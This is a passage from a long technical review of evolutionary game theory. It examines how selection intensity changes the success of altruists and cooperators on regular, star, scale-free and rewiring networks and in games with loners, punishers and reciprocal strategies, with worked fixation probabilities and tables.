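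The same kind of luck let strong selection reverse the outcome in a well-mixed population with relatedness of 0.4. A modeller who replaced the random gift with its average would conclude that strong selection helps altruists on this ring, when it hurts this kind of altruist.

### Grids under weak and strong selection

On a grid, a lineage can break into many pieces, and no exact formula covers every selection intensity. One can still compare the two extremes. Suppose each site on a square grid has four neighbours, updating is death-birth, b = 3 and c = 1. Under weak selection altruists lose, because b/c = 3 is less than the number of neighbours, 4.

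Now suppose selection is so strong that the competitor with the highest payoff always wins, and a straight front divides altruists from defectors. When a defector at the front dies, the altruist next to it has three altruistic neighbours and earns 9 − 4 = 5, while the highest-earning defector competing for the site earns 3, so the altruist wins. When an altruist at the front dies, an altruist further back earns 8 and the defector earns 3, so the front never retreats. A straight front advances whenever b exceeds 2c, half the threshold under weak selection.

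However, the front does not stay straight. Two defectors side by side between advancing altruists earn 6 each, more than the altruists' 5, so such pairs can persist, and the likely result is a mixture of the two types. A lone altruist on this grid earns −4 against 0 and almost never spreads far enough to form a front.

In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang and colleagues show a similar contrast on a grid of 100 × 100 individuals under death-birth updating. In their game, mutual cooperators each get 1, a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.7, and all other payoffs are 0. At β = 0.01, the pattern resembled pure drift and one strategy soon took over. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors persisted in a shifting mixture. A fixation probability is of little use for describing a population that stays mixed for longer than anyone will observe it.

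Simulations and weak-selection theory have often led to different conclusions about networks, and *Evolutionary game theory* traces this to selection intensity. The review covers simulations of grids with eight neighbours under the Fermi rule, at intensities of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At high intensity, the grid changed the outcome a great deal, and in different ways for different games. As intensity fell, the effect became weaker and more similar across games. The review concludes that results from the limits of strong and weak selection are not comparable, and that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of the network.

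The modified payoff matrix explains part of this. If a game is scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0, the correction m depends only on S − T, where S is the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector and T is that defector's payoff. A game with S = −0.5 and T = 0.5, where the best choice is to match one's partner, therefore receives the same correction as a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5. Simulations under strong selection generally show different, often opposite, effects on these two kinds of game.

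Weak-selection theory usually starts from a single mutant, while the simulations in the review started with cooperators making up about half of the population. Such a population already contains blocks of altruists, so it skips the stage at which strong selection harms altruists most. If individuals always copy their most successful neighbour, one 3 × 2 block of cooperators on the eight-neighbour grid can be enough to take over in games where straight fronts of cooperators advance. The initial share then hardly matters, as long as the grid is large enough to contain such a block by chance.

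Pavlogiannis and colleagues started from single mutants under strong selection, on two-dimensional grids with four neighbours. Under death-birth updating, defectors were favoured in small and moderate populations. This fits the founder's difficulty, but it does not clearly isolate the effect of selection intensity, because b/c > k is not sufficient to favour cooperation in small populations even when selection is weak.

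### How far the theory reaches

Wang and colleagues (2026) review what theorists can now calculate. Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, equal numbers of neighbours and no triangles (no two neighbours of an individual are neighbours of each other). The eight-neighbour grid violates the last condition. A newer method, coalescent theory, is exact for any network, but only under weak selection. It traces pairs of individuals back to their common ancestor under pure drift to find the chance that they share a strategy, then adds payoffs as a small disturbance.

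The exact calculation for weak selection uses a matrix with N² rows and N² columns, where N is the population size. A population of about 1,000 already exceeds a laptop's memory, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000 individuals. By comparison, a laptop can simulate a grid of 160,000 individuals. At arbitrary selection intensities, the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with population size, so it is feasible only for special networks such as the ring and the star.

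Results from the weak-selection limit can't safely be extrapolated to stronger selection. Wang and colleagues' weak-selection equations for games with any number of players and strategies matched earlier simulations at higher intensities only qualitatively. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, studied individuals who interact with others similar to them in several traits. They found that conditions that separate by trait under weak selection no longer predict average cooperation under stronger selection.

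Simulation is difficult under strong selection because fixation becomes so rare. Pavlogiannis and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions per setting and still describe the ratio of the two fixation probabilities as unstable, since both are small. On the ring of 100 at β = 5, a lone altruist takes over about once in 22,000 attempts, so 10,000 runs would most likely contain no successes. A modeller could easily take this as proof that altruism cannot spread there, even though b/c is above the threshold and established altruists would almost never lose the ring to a defector.

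## Testing the claim on unequal and changing networks

Unlike regular networks, most social networks are unequal. A few people have many contacts and most have few. People also drop contacts and make new ones. Both features can change how selection intensity affects altruism, and inequality produces the clearest counterexample to the claim.

### The star

McAvoy and colleagues found their "sweet spot" on a star, a network with one central individual, the hub, and leaves linked only to the hub. They used birth-death updating, which never favours altruists on a regular network. On a star, a leaf's offspring always replaces the hub, and the hub's offspring replaces a random leaf.

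An altruist here pays c once and splits b equally among its neighbours. An altruistic leaf therefore gives the whole of b to the hub, while an altruistic hub spreads its gift thinly over all the leaves. For ten individuals with b = 5 and c = 1, and mutants that are equally likely to appear anywhere, the exact fixation formulas give:

| β | Altruist on a leaf captures the hub before dying | Altruistic hub with one altruistic leaf gains a second before losing the hub | Lone altruist takes over | Lone defector takes over | Altruists' long-run share |
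|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 10% | 9.3% | 10.7% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 14% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 24% | 15.0% | 6.6% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 12.0% | 8.4% | 59% |
| 1 | 2% | 78% | 1.7% | 9.8% | 15% |

Weak selection disfavours altruists relative to both neutral mutants and defectors. At selection intensities between β ≈ 0.13 and β ≈ 0.57, a lone altruist is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and at higher intensities it is less likely again. Both readings of the claim fail here, because altruists do better at β = 0.3 than under any weaker selection.

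The second and third columns show why. A new altruist usually starts on a leaf, where it earns −1 and raises the payoff of a defecting hub to 5. It can place an offspring on the hub only by luck, and strong selection makes this unlikely. Once the hub and one leaf are altruistic, the hub earns 4 and each defecting leaf earns 0.56. Selection must then be strong enough for the hub's higher payoff to help it spread to other leaves before one of the eight defecting leaves replaces it. Each altruistic leaf it adds raises its payoff by another 5, so after two or three the rest usually follow. At β = 0.01 the hub's payoff has little effect on its reproduction, and at β = 1 altruists almost never reach the hub.

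### How altruists share the benefit and where mutants appear

The result depends on how altruists distribute their help. It also holds when each altruist gives the whole benefit to one random neighbour, but not in the classical version of the game, in which an altruist pays c separately to give b to each neighbour. An altruistic hub then pays c nine times. With one altruistic leaf it earns 5 − 9 = −4, while every defecting leaf earns 5, and it needs three altruistic leaves to earn more than they do. Selection strong enough to help such a hub is too strong for altruists to reach that number.

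The results also depend on where mutants appear. The table assumes that they can appear anywhere, as when individuals try out new behaviours. If mutations happen at birth, mutants appear where offspring land. In a population of defectors everyone reproduces equally often, so nine in ten births come from leaves, whose offspring land on the hub. Nine in ten mutants therefore start on the hub, where a neutral mutant is soon replaced. This lowers a neutral mutant's overall chance of taking over from 10 per cent to 2.2. The altruist's chance still rises above the neutral value at intermediate intensities, peaking at about 3.4 per cent near β = 0.4.

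The effect on defectors is larger. In a population of altruists the hub earns far more than anyone else, so under strong selection it produces nearly all the offspring. Defectors that arise by mutation at birth therefore almost always appear on leaves, where they quickly lose. At β = 1, altruists' long-run share is almost 100 per cent if mutations happen at birth, but 15 per cent if mutants can appear anywhere, because one mutant defector in ten then starts on the hub, where it earns 45 and nearly always takes over.

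This also affects the classical version of the game. With mutations at birth, its altruists never beat a neutral mutant, but they do beat defectors under strong selection. So an assumption about mutation that makes no difference on a regular network can make the four tests of being favoured disagree.

### A star of 2,000

The advantage grows with the size of the star. With 2,000 individuals and mutations at birth, McAvoy and colleagues found that an altruist's fixation probability peaks just below β = 1, at nearly 140 times the neutral value. The peak is still only about one in 14,000, because a neutral mutant on the star takes over about once in two million attempts. Both probabilities are lower than the one in 2,000 for a neutral mutant in a well-mixed population of the same size.

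If mutants can appear anywhere, nearly all start on leaves, and an altruist's chance of taking over the population reaches almost 10 per cent, against one in 2,000 for a neutral mutant. Altruists on leaves do well in a large star because only the hub's offspring can replace them, and those offspring rarely land on any particular leaf. At β = 1, altruists that have spread from a leaf to the hub have only about a 3 per cent chance of gaining a second leaf before they lose the hub. But the altruist on the first leaf usually survives and can spread to the hub again, and repeated attempts raise the chance of gaining a second leaf to about 14 per cent.

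With mutations at birth, large star networks have a second, lower peak, at a selection intensity near β = 2.2 for a star of 2,000 individuals. This peak comes from mutants who start on the hub, where they can withstand stronger selection. A larger benefit raises both peaks and moves them to lower intensities. But at any fixed intensity, the altruist's chance of taking over eventually falls to zero as the benefit grows, because the first altruists give so much to the defectors they compete with.

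McAvoy and colleagues believe theirs is the first demonstration that selection can favour altruism under birth-death updating. Most researchers think weak selection cannot do so on any other network, but the question is still open. No real population is shaped like a star, but many networks contain a hub whose neighbours have few other links, and such a hub can behave like a small star. Under strong selection, an altruistic hub with only altruistic neighbours can also nearly freeze the population, as a block of altruists can on a ring, while defectors survive elsewhere in the network.

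### Networks with a few well-connected individuals

Larger unequal networks have to be studied by simulation. *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco, 2012) compared two kinds of network, each with 1,000 individuals and an average of four neighbours. In the equal network, everyone had exactly four neighbours. The unequal one was a scale-free network, which grows as newcomers link preferentially to individuals who already have many links, so a few become hubs.

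Individuals copied neighbours under the Fermi rule, with payoffs summed over all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned λ and the cooperator earned 1 − λ. This is the donation game with b = λ and c = λ − 1, so at λ = 1.25 the benefit is five times the cost.

*Characterization of Self-organization Processes in Complex Networks* (Pinheiro, 2015) shows that outcomes on equal networks were very sensitive to selection intensity, β. At λ = 1.01, defectors had the advantage at every mixture when β was below about 0.3, and the population drifted as β approached zero. Above 0.3, cooperators and defectors coexisted, but above about 50, defectors again came close to dominating. Even coexistence needed a benefit 101 times the cost, which fits the finding that the Fermi rule does not help altruists on regular networks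 when selection is weak.

The scale-free networks were less sensitive to selection intensity. The outcome depended more on the initial share of cooperators than on the precise intensity. At λ = 1.25, cooperators tended to take over at most intensities if their initial share was above a threshold, which fell towards zero as β rose to about 0.28 and then increased slightly.

In both kinds of network, for a wide range of λ, the final share of cooperators was highest at an intermediate intensity. Pinheiro explains this for the scale-free networks by comparing average payoffs when half the population cooperates. At λ = 1.25 they are:

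| Number of neighbours | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 18.28 | 30.55 |
| Medium | 2.93 | 4.89 |
| Few | 0.84 | 1.41 |

A defector always earns more than a cooperator with a similar number of neighbours, but a cooperating hub earns far more than a defector with few neighbours. At β = 0.1, a defector with few neighbours copies a cooperating hub 84 per cent of the time, while the chance that one individual with few neighbours copies another is close to 50 per cent. The same β therefore produces strong selection on hubs and weak selection on everyone else.

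That combination helps cooperators because hubs change their own surroundings. A cooperating hub's payoff rises as neighbours copy it and start to help it, while a defecting hub's payoff falls as neighbours copy it and stop helping. Pinheiro describes defectors as victims of their own success. At higher intensities, individuals with medium and small numbers of neighbours also reliably copy each other in response to small payoff advantages, which favour defectors. The decline in cooperation coincided with this change.

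These simulations started with half the population cooperating, so they provide little evidence about whether altruism could spread from a single altruist. They do show that the selection intensity that best sustains cooperation can be well above the weak-selection limit.

### How general is the intermediate optimum?

Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, report that Szolnoki and colleagues also found an intermediate optimum for the prisoner's dilemma in 2009. Czárán and Scheuring describe this optimum as a consistent finding across structured populations, whatever the payoffs, though their own game was an exception.

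One study simulated 90,000 individuals on a grid. Each played in a group with its eight neighbours, and everyone in the group received a benefit of 1 if at least a given number cooperated. When that number was four and nobody moved, weaker selection led to more cooperators if cooperation cost 0.15, and stronger selection led to more if it cost 0.20 or above.

Stronger selection broke large patches of cooperators or defectors into smaller ones, which favoured whichever type was rarer. When cooperators gave up little, defectors were rare, and stronger selection made it easier for a lone defector to establish itself among cooperators. When cooperators gave up a lot, they survived only in clusters large enough to meet the threshold. Strong selection kept these clusters compact, so when defectors split one in two, both parts were often still large enough to grow. Under weak selection, clusters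 had ragged edges, and the fragments that defectors cut off were usually too small to survive.

The comparison with altruism on networks is limited because cooperation in a threshold game is not altruism in the strict sense. In addition, Czárán and Scheuring used linear pairwise imitation, so their simulations could not have found an optimum at a selection intensity above the maximum that rule allows.

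### When people can change their links

On a fixed network, an altruist cannot leave its defecting neighbours. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, let individuals replace unwanted neighbours. Cooperators and defectors both prefer links to cooperators, whom defectors can exploit. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator wants to redirect the link to one of the defector's other neighbours, and the defector wants to keep it. Under the Fermi formula, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way.

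One simulation followed 1,000 individuals with an average of 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators at the start. Strategies spread by the Fermi rule, and W was the number of link changes per strategy change. With benefit b = 2, cost c = 1 and selection intensity β = 0.005, cooperators disappeared when W was small and took over when it was above about 4. On a fixed network, the rule b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours, would have required a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

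Weaker selection lowered the value of W that cooperators needed. Santos and colleagues explain that cooperators are usually less successful at first, and weaker selection lets them survive longer, which gives them time to find each other. They also varied β separately for copying and for disputes over links, and lowering either one let cooperators win at higher temptations to defect. In disputes over links, a low β makes a successful defector less able to hold on to the cooperators it exploits.

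Selection here is weak only in relative terms. Helping 30 neighbours costs 30 units, so even at β = 0.005 the product of intensity, cost and population size is 150, far from the weak-selection limit. Within the range tested, cooperators did better when selection was weaker.

### Why copying can favour altruists when payoffs do not

Extra time is only part of the explanation. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Selection pressure transforms the nature of social dilemmas in adaptive networks*, showed that changing links affect evolution by altering both what each strategy earns and who copies whom. The effect on copying dominates under weak selection but plays only a minor role under strong selection.

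A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose half the population is altruistic, each altruist has 40 links, each defector has 20, and the links connect individuals at random. Two thirds of everyone's neighbours are then altruists. With b = 2 and c = 1:

- an altruist earns 40 × (2 × 2/3 − 1) = 13.3
- a defector earns 20 × 2 × 2/3 = 26.7

Under the Fermi rule, a random individual compares itself with a random neighbour. A defector picks an altruist two thirds of the time, but an altruist picks a defector only one third of the time. The number of altruists therefore rises 2 × exp(−13.3β) times as often as it falls. The factor of 2 comes from the links and does not depend on β, while the exponential comes from payoffs and shrinks as β grows. Altruists tend to increase only when β is below 0.052.

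This supports the ambitious reading of the claim, but for a different reason from Mullon and Lehmann's. Altruism does better than a neutral trait here even when payoffs have no effect on copying, because people prefer to be linked to altruists and so see them more often. A low β in such a model means only that payoffs have little influence on what spreads, and behaviour may still have a large influence.

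The effect on copying may also explain a puzzling result in Wu, Zhou and colleagues' *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (2010). In their model, links break at random with a probability that depends on the two strategies, and one of the two individuals then finds a new partner. Assuming that links change much faster than strategies, they derived the rule that cooperation is stable only if links between cooperators and defectors are sufficiently more fragile than links between two cooperators. Simulations matched the rule under strong selection. Under weak selection, nearly everyone cooperated in part of the range where the rule predicted little cooperation.

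They attribute the mismatch to the finite population and to approximations in their treatment of links. But their rule uses the replicator equation for a well-mixed population, in which links change payoffs but not who copies whom. If cooperators in the simulations had more links than defectors, the rule would underestimate cooperation most under weak selection, which is the pattern they found.

Strong selection does not rule out cooperation on changing networks if links change fast enough. Pinheiro simulated a similar rewiring model at β = 10, with 1,000 individuals, an average of four links and a benefit six times the cost. In two example runs that started with half the population cooperating, cooperators died out when 25 per cent of steps changed a link instead of a strategy, and took over when 35 per cent did. They declined at first in both runs. With faster rewiring, the network came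 to favour them after about six generations, while enough of them were left to benefit. With slower rewiring this took about 20 generations, which was too late.

### Moving away from defectors

Individuals can also change their neighbours by moving. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011) models individuals on a square grid with half its sites empty. In each round, two random neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator who meets a defector then moves to an empty site nearby, if there is one. If two defectors meet, one of them moves. After a number of rounds, everyone compares payoffs with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule.

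When individuals could move only one step at a time, cooperators always won under weak selection. Under very strong selection they mostly vanished, and survived only if they gave up little by cooperating and individuals played many rounds before comparing payoffs.

Weak selection helps partly because it gives cooperators time to gather in clusters before defectors displace them. Under strong selection, a cooperator who moves has usually just been exploited, and its low payoff puts it at a disadvantage at the next comparison. It may also move back and forth between two bad neighbourhoods, because it only knows about its last encounter.

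Movement also affects copying. Defectors drive each other away and end up scattered with few neighbours, so others rarely compare themselves with a defector. Like extra links, this gives cooperators an advantage that does not depend on payoffs. When individuals could move anywhere on the grid, cooperation survived in a narrower range of conditions because defectors could land inside clusters of cooperators.

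### When stronger selection helps

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, found conditions under which stronger selection is better for altruism when individuals can choose their neighbours, although rewiring and migration models might suggest that weak selection is always best in that case. In their model, each individual gives a fraction x of the full gift, from 0 for a defector to 1 for a full altruist. The strength of a link represents how often two individuals interact, and it adjusts immediately to the average of their two fractions. Two full altruists therefore have a link of strength 1, a full altruist and a defector have one of strength ½, and two defectors do not interact. Individuals gradually move towards the behaviour of their neighbours, and move faster towards those with higher payoffs, according to the Fermi formula.

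Suppose a share w of a very large population starts as full altruists and the rest as defectors. Per potential partner, an altruist gains bw and loses c(1 + w)/2, while a defector gains bw/2 and loses nothing. The altruist has the higher payoff if w is greater than c/(b − c), which is a quarter when b = 5 and c = 1.

The two groups then converge on giving the same fraction, L. An individual who gives slightly more than L strengthens all its links by half the increase. For each unit of increase, it gains bL/2 from interacting more often, but loses cL on its existing interactions and cL/2 on the additional ones. Giving more is therefore advantageous if b is greater than 3c.

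Russell and colleagues proved that if b is at least 3c and w lies strictly between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), the final level of cooperation never falls as β rises, and approaches 100 per cent under very strong selection. At β = 0 the final level is √(w(1 + w)/2), or 61 per cent if half the population starts as altruists. This exceeds the initial 50 per cent because altruists have stronger links and so influence others more, even when payoffs do not count. Stronger selection adds to that advantage here, but worked against it in the example with 40 and 20 links. Russell and colleagues also calculated that weaker selection led to more cooperation when b was just below 3c.

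The results of these models therefore differ depending on who earns more once links have adjusted. Weak selection is better for altruists if they still earn less than defectors and so depend on having more links or more influence, while strong selection is better if they gain more from their extra links than they lose by helping.

An altruist whose links make up for its costs gains from its own behaviour, which West and colleagues would define as mutual benefit, not altruism. Russell and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than the star, where an altruist on a leaf bears its cost without that return. Their result also requires a substantial group of altruists at the start. The required share falls as the benefit grows but never reaches zero, so a lone altruist in a very large population still faces the founder's difficulty.

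## Testing the claim with more than two strategies

Most of the calculations so far compare a strategy that helps with one that does not. Real populations also contain individuals who help only under certain conditions, who punish defectors or who refuse to take part. In a two-player game with two strategies, where individuals copy each other by the Fermi rule, the same strategy has the larger long-run share at every selection intensity. With three strategies, the one with the largest share can change as selection gets stronger, so a result for weak selection may not hold under stronger selection.

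### A Markov chain between uniform populations

When mutations are rare, a population nearly always consists of a single type. Each mutant's lineage takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears, so the population jumps from one uniform state to another. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed that one can then ignore the mixed states. What remains is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, with one state per strategy. For K strategies the method has three steps:

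1. For every ordered pair of strategies i and j, calculate the fixation probability of a lone j-player among i-players, using the formula for two strategies.
2. Divide it by K − 1, because the next mutant is equally likely to have any of the other K − 1 strategies. The result is the chance that the next mutant turns a population of i-players into one of j-players.
3. Find the shares at which the flow into each strategy equals the flow out of it. These are the long-run shares.

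Without selection all jumps are equally likely and every strategy has a long-run share of 1/K, which replaces one half as the neutral benchmark.

Some games require rarer mutations than others. According to *How small are small mutation rates?*, a rate below 1/(N ln N), or about one in 460 for a population of 100, is enough for most games. The limit of one in 10,000 given earlier is stricter and ensures that new mutants rarely interrupt a takeover. If two strategies can coexist in a stable mixture, the rate must be below exp(−N)/√N, or about 10⁻⁴⁵ for the same population. No real mutation rate is that low, so the chain is unreliable for such games unless selection is weak.

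### Altruists, defectors and loners

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 becomes a three-strategy game if some individuals are loners, who refuse to play. Suppose a loner earns 1, and so does anyone who is paired with one. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Altruist | Defector | Loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Loner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

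Defectors can invade altruists, loners can invade defectors, and altruists can invade loners once there are two of them. In a population of ten at β = 0.5, the Fermi rule gives these fixation probabilities:

| Lone mutant | Among altruists | Among defectors | Among loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | – | 0.12% | 16.2% |
| Defector | 48.7% | – | 4.0% |
| Loner | 2.2% | 29.5% | – |

The shares that balance these flows are 16.1 per cent altruists, 33.3 per cent defectors and 50.5 per cent loners. For defectors, for instance, the inflow is 0.161 × 48.7 + 0.505 × 4.0 and the outflow is 0.333 × (0.12 + 29.5), and both come to 9.9. (The factor 1/(K − 1) is the same on both sides.) Repeating the calculation at other intensities gives these long-run shares:

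| β | Altruists | Defectors | Loners | Altruists if nobody can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32% | 34% | 33% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 33% | 51% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 17% | 24% | 59% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 21% | 21% | 58% | practically 0 |
| no upper limit | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

Defectors are the most common type when selection is weak, and loners are when it is strong. Altruists are rarest at intermediate intensities and become more common again as selection strengthens further. Under strong selection the population keeps cycling through the three strategies, and altruists can return once loners are common. A lone altruist among loners earns exactly what they earn, so it has an even chance of gaining a second altruist, after which both earn more than the loners.

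Altruists never exceed the neutral share of one third here, so the ambitious reading of the claim fails. The modest reading is only partly right, because altruists do better under very strong selection than under moderate selection. If the benefit b were 12 instead of 3, altruists would be the most common type under weak selection, but loners would still be the most common under very strong selection.

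*Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) analyzes a similar game between cooperators, defectors and loners. With b = 1, a cost of 0.1 for cooperating and a cost of 0.1 for taking part, cooperators and defectors swap ranks at a "crossing intensity". They also swap ranks on a ring, though the example for death-birth updating uses a much higher cost of cooperating, 0.55.

### Why the ranking changes

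Under weak selection, a strategy's long-run share depends on the sum of its payoff gaps against all its rivals. In the example, the altruists' gap against defectors, summed over one to nine altruists, is −12, and their summed gap against loners is +4, for a total of −8. The total is +8 for defectors and 0 for loners. Each strategy's share is approximately 1/3 + (β/9) × total, which gives 32.4 per cent altruists and 34.2 per cent defectors at β = 0.01.

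Wu and colleagues explain in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that under strong selection, each pair of strategies has a winner, and populations move towards it even if it wins only narrowly. A strategy that loses badly to one rival and narrowly beats another can therefore do poorly when selection is weak and much better when it is strong.

The main example is a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and altruistic punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate intensities. This happens whether fitness is a linear or an exponential function of payoff, so the choice of function does not cause it.

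Drift between punishers and cooperators explains the change. When nobody defects, both get the same payoff, so cooperators can replace punishers by chance. Defectors then invade the cooperators. A lone punisher among defectors loses payoff by punishing everyone it meets, so once selection is strong enough the population almost never returns to punishment. Weak selection gives more weight to the heavy losses that a few defectors suffer among many punishers.

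### Agreement at both extremes is not enough

A cautious modeller might calculate the shares under very weak and very strong selection and trust the ranking if the two agree. Wu and colleagues proved that this is unsafe. Their theorem covers every copying rule in which the chance of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference. For any selection intensity one chooses, and a sufficiently large population, there is a three-strategy game with two properties:

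- All three strategies are equally common both without selection and in the limit of strong selection.
- At the chosen intensity, at least two strategies swap ranks.

One study measured how often rankings change by generating games at random, drawing every payoff independently from either a normal or a uniform distribution. It calculated the strategies' long-run shares under the Fermi rule over a wide range of selection intensities. About a quarter of three-strategy games had at least one change in rank, and one example had four. With more strategies, changes quickly became more frequent, until nearly every game had at least one.

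These counts show that rank changes are common enough for a modeller to look for them. They do not give the probability of a rank change in a model of altruism, because payoffs in such models are not independent random numbers. One cost and one benefit typically determine many of those payoffs.

The mutation rate can also change how strategies rank, even under weak selection. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) gives a three-strategy example in a population of 30 with a selection intensity of 0.003. As the mutation rate changes, the strategies take six orderings relative to the neutral share of one third. A ranking from the Markov chain therefore holds only for rare mutations.

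### Two strategies and three players

Even with two strategies, the ranking can change if more than two players interact at once, and it then depends on the copying rule. Let g(x) be the probability of copying someone whose payoff advantage, multiplied by β, is x. Let Δ(i) be the first strategy's payoff advantage when i players use it. The first strategy's long-run share divided by the second's is the product of g(βΔ(i))/g(−βΔ(i)) over every i.

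Under the Fermi rule, as in two-player games, the sum of the payoff gaps between the two strategies determines which has the larger share at every β. Suppose four individuals play a three-player game in which the first strategy's payoff advantage is 3 when one individual uses it, −2 when two do and −2 when three do. The sum is −1, so the second strategy has the larger share at every β. Other S-shaped rules give large gaps extra weight.

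If the probability of copying is instead (1 + erf(x))/2, where erf is the error function from statistics, the curve looks much like the Fermi curve but approaches 0 and 1 faster. Under strong selection, each gap then contributes roughly its square. The single gap of 3 contributes 9 and the two gaps of 2 together contribute 8, so the first strategy has the larger share above β ≈ 1.4. Wu and colleagues found this kind of reversal under the error function in a three-player game whose ranking never changed under the Fermi rule.

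In a two-player game, the gaps change linearly with the number of players, which prevents such a reversal under any rule of this type. Public goods games usually have larger groups. In those games, the stable ranking under the Fermi rule comes from the rule itself and may not hold if people copy slightly differently.

### When players can opt out of a game with punishment

In the public goods game with punishment, defectors led at moderate intensities because the population could not escape from them. If players can also opt out for a small fixed payoff, loners replace defectors, and cooperators and punishers can then replace loners. In the limit of strong selection, the chances that a lone mutant takes over are:

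- 1 for a defector among cooperators and for a loner among defectors
- 1/2 for a cooperator or a punisher among loners
- 1/N for a cooperator among punishers and for a punisher among cooperators
- 0 for every other pair

When the flows between states balance, cooperators, defectors and loners are equally common, and punishers are N/2 + 1 times as common as each of them. In a population of 100, punishers therefore have a long-run share of 94 per cent. The first suitable mutant takes over a population in any other state, but a population of punishers can change only by drift.

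Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, studied this game when each person who opts out also changes the size of the common pool. Contributing cost 1, and the pool tripled in value. With an opt-out payoff of 1 and β = 1, the long-run shares were:

| Effect of each non-participant on the pool | Most common type | Share of punishers |
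|---|---|---|
| None | Punishers, 86% | 86% |
| Adds 1 | Punishers, 88% | 88% |
| Removes 1 | Loners, 85% | 13% |

At selection intensities below about 1, all four strategies coexisted. Under stronger selection, punishers dominated in the first two cases and loners in the third. If loners shrink the pool, a few contributors among them earn too little to spread. Punishers' share was also near zero in most of 10,000 randomly chosen parameter sets when opting out carried a penalty, because loners could not then replace defectors. Strong selection helps punishers only if loners can replace defectors and contributors can spread among loners.

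The result also depends on who can punish whom. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares three versions of the game. The first has the four strategies above. The second has nine, because defectors can punish cooperators too, while loners neither punish nor suffer punishment. Under strong selection, these two versions led to the same amount of cooperation. Cooperation collapsed in the third version, which has 24 strategies because everyone, including loners, can punish and be punished.

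### Punishment that people can see coming

Instead of punishing defectors one by one, which is costly, people can pay in advance for a shared institution, such as a police force. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) models such an institution in groups of five, drawn from a population of 100. Contributing costs 1 and gives a total of 3 to the other members but nothing to the contributor. Paying for the institution costs 0.7, and if at least one member pays, the institution fines everyone who does not contribute 1.5. Opting out earns 1.

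Because everyone knows whether the institution exists before deciding whether to contribute, there can be opportunists as well as loners, defectors, cooperators and punishers. Opportunists never pay for the institution and contribute only if it exists.

At a selection intensity of 0.01 the population moved in endless cycles, with loners the most common type. At 100 it quickly settled into a stable mixture of about 77 per cent opportunists and 23 per cent punishers. These shares follow from the payoffs. A punisher always earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four members is a punisher, and otherwise 0. If x is the share of opportunists, the two earn the same when 2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3, which gives x = 0.77. In this mixture, all members contribute in 73 per cent of groups.

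The Markov chain between uniform populations predicted the simulated shares well at selection intensities below about 0.1. It failed above 1 because the population stayed in a mixture of strategies instead of returning to a single one. The simulations used a mutation rate of 0.001, far above the limit for games with stable mixtures.

Schoenmakers and colleagues found that, under strong selection, removing opportunists from their model left loners, defectors, cooperators and punishers in the ratio 2:2:2:1. When they also removed loners, everyone defected. The effect of strong selection on cooperation therefore depends on which strategies the model includes.

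### Reciprocity with many strategies

Repeated games allow many more conditional strategies. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* applies the Markov chain to populations of 100 whose members occasionally make mistakes. The first set of strategies consists of the four that respond only to the partner's last move:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat
- the reverse of tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the partner has defected

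At a selection intensity of 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over a population of defectors, slightly higher than a neutral mutant's. After a takeover, the population drifts back to defection through unconditional cooperation, as described earlier. Defectors have a long-run share of 62 per cent, and they are also the most common strategy at an intensity of 10.

If players also remember their own last move, there are 16 strategies. One of them is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if it earned a high payoff and otherwise switches. A defector can exploit it only every other round and earns b/2 on average, while two players who use the strategy earn b − c each. It therefore resists defectors if b is more than 2c. When c was low, the share of win-stay, lose-shift was 26 per cent at an intensity of 0.1, against 11 per cent for defectors, and approached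 100 per cent under strong selection.

Nowak went further in the 2026 study of direct reciprocity by letting every response be a probability. The simulations also used much higher mutation rates, so the Markov chain between uniform populations does not apply. Helping cost 95 per cent of the benefit, which leaves partners very little to gain from cooperating. Cooperation depended on selection intensity as follows:

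| β | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost no cooperation in populations of 100, 500 or 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 | In large populations, cooperation most of the time over a broad range of mutation rates |
| 1,000 | Cooperation over a narrower range, starting at higher mutation rates |
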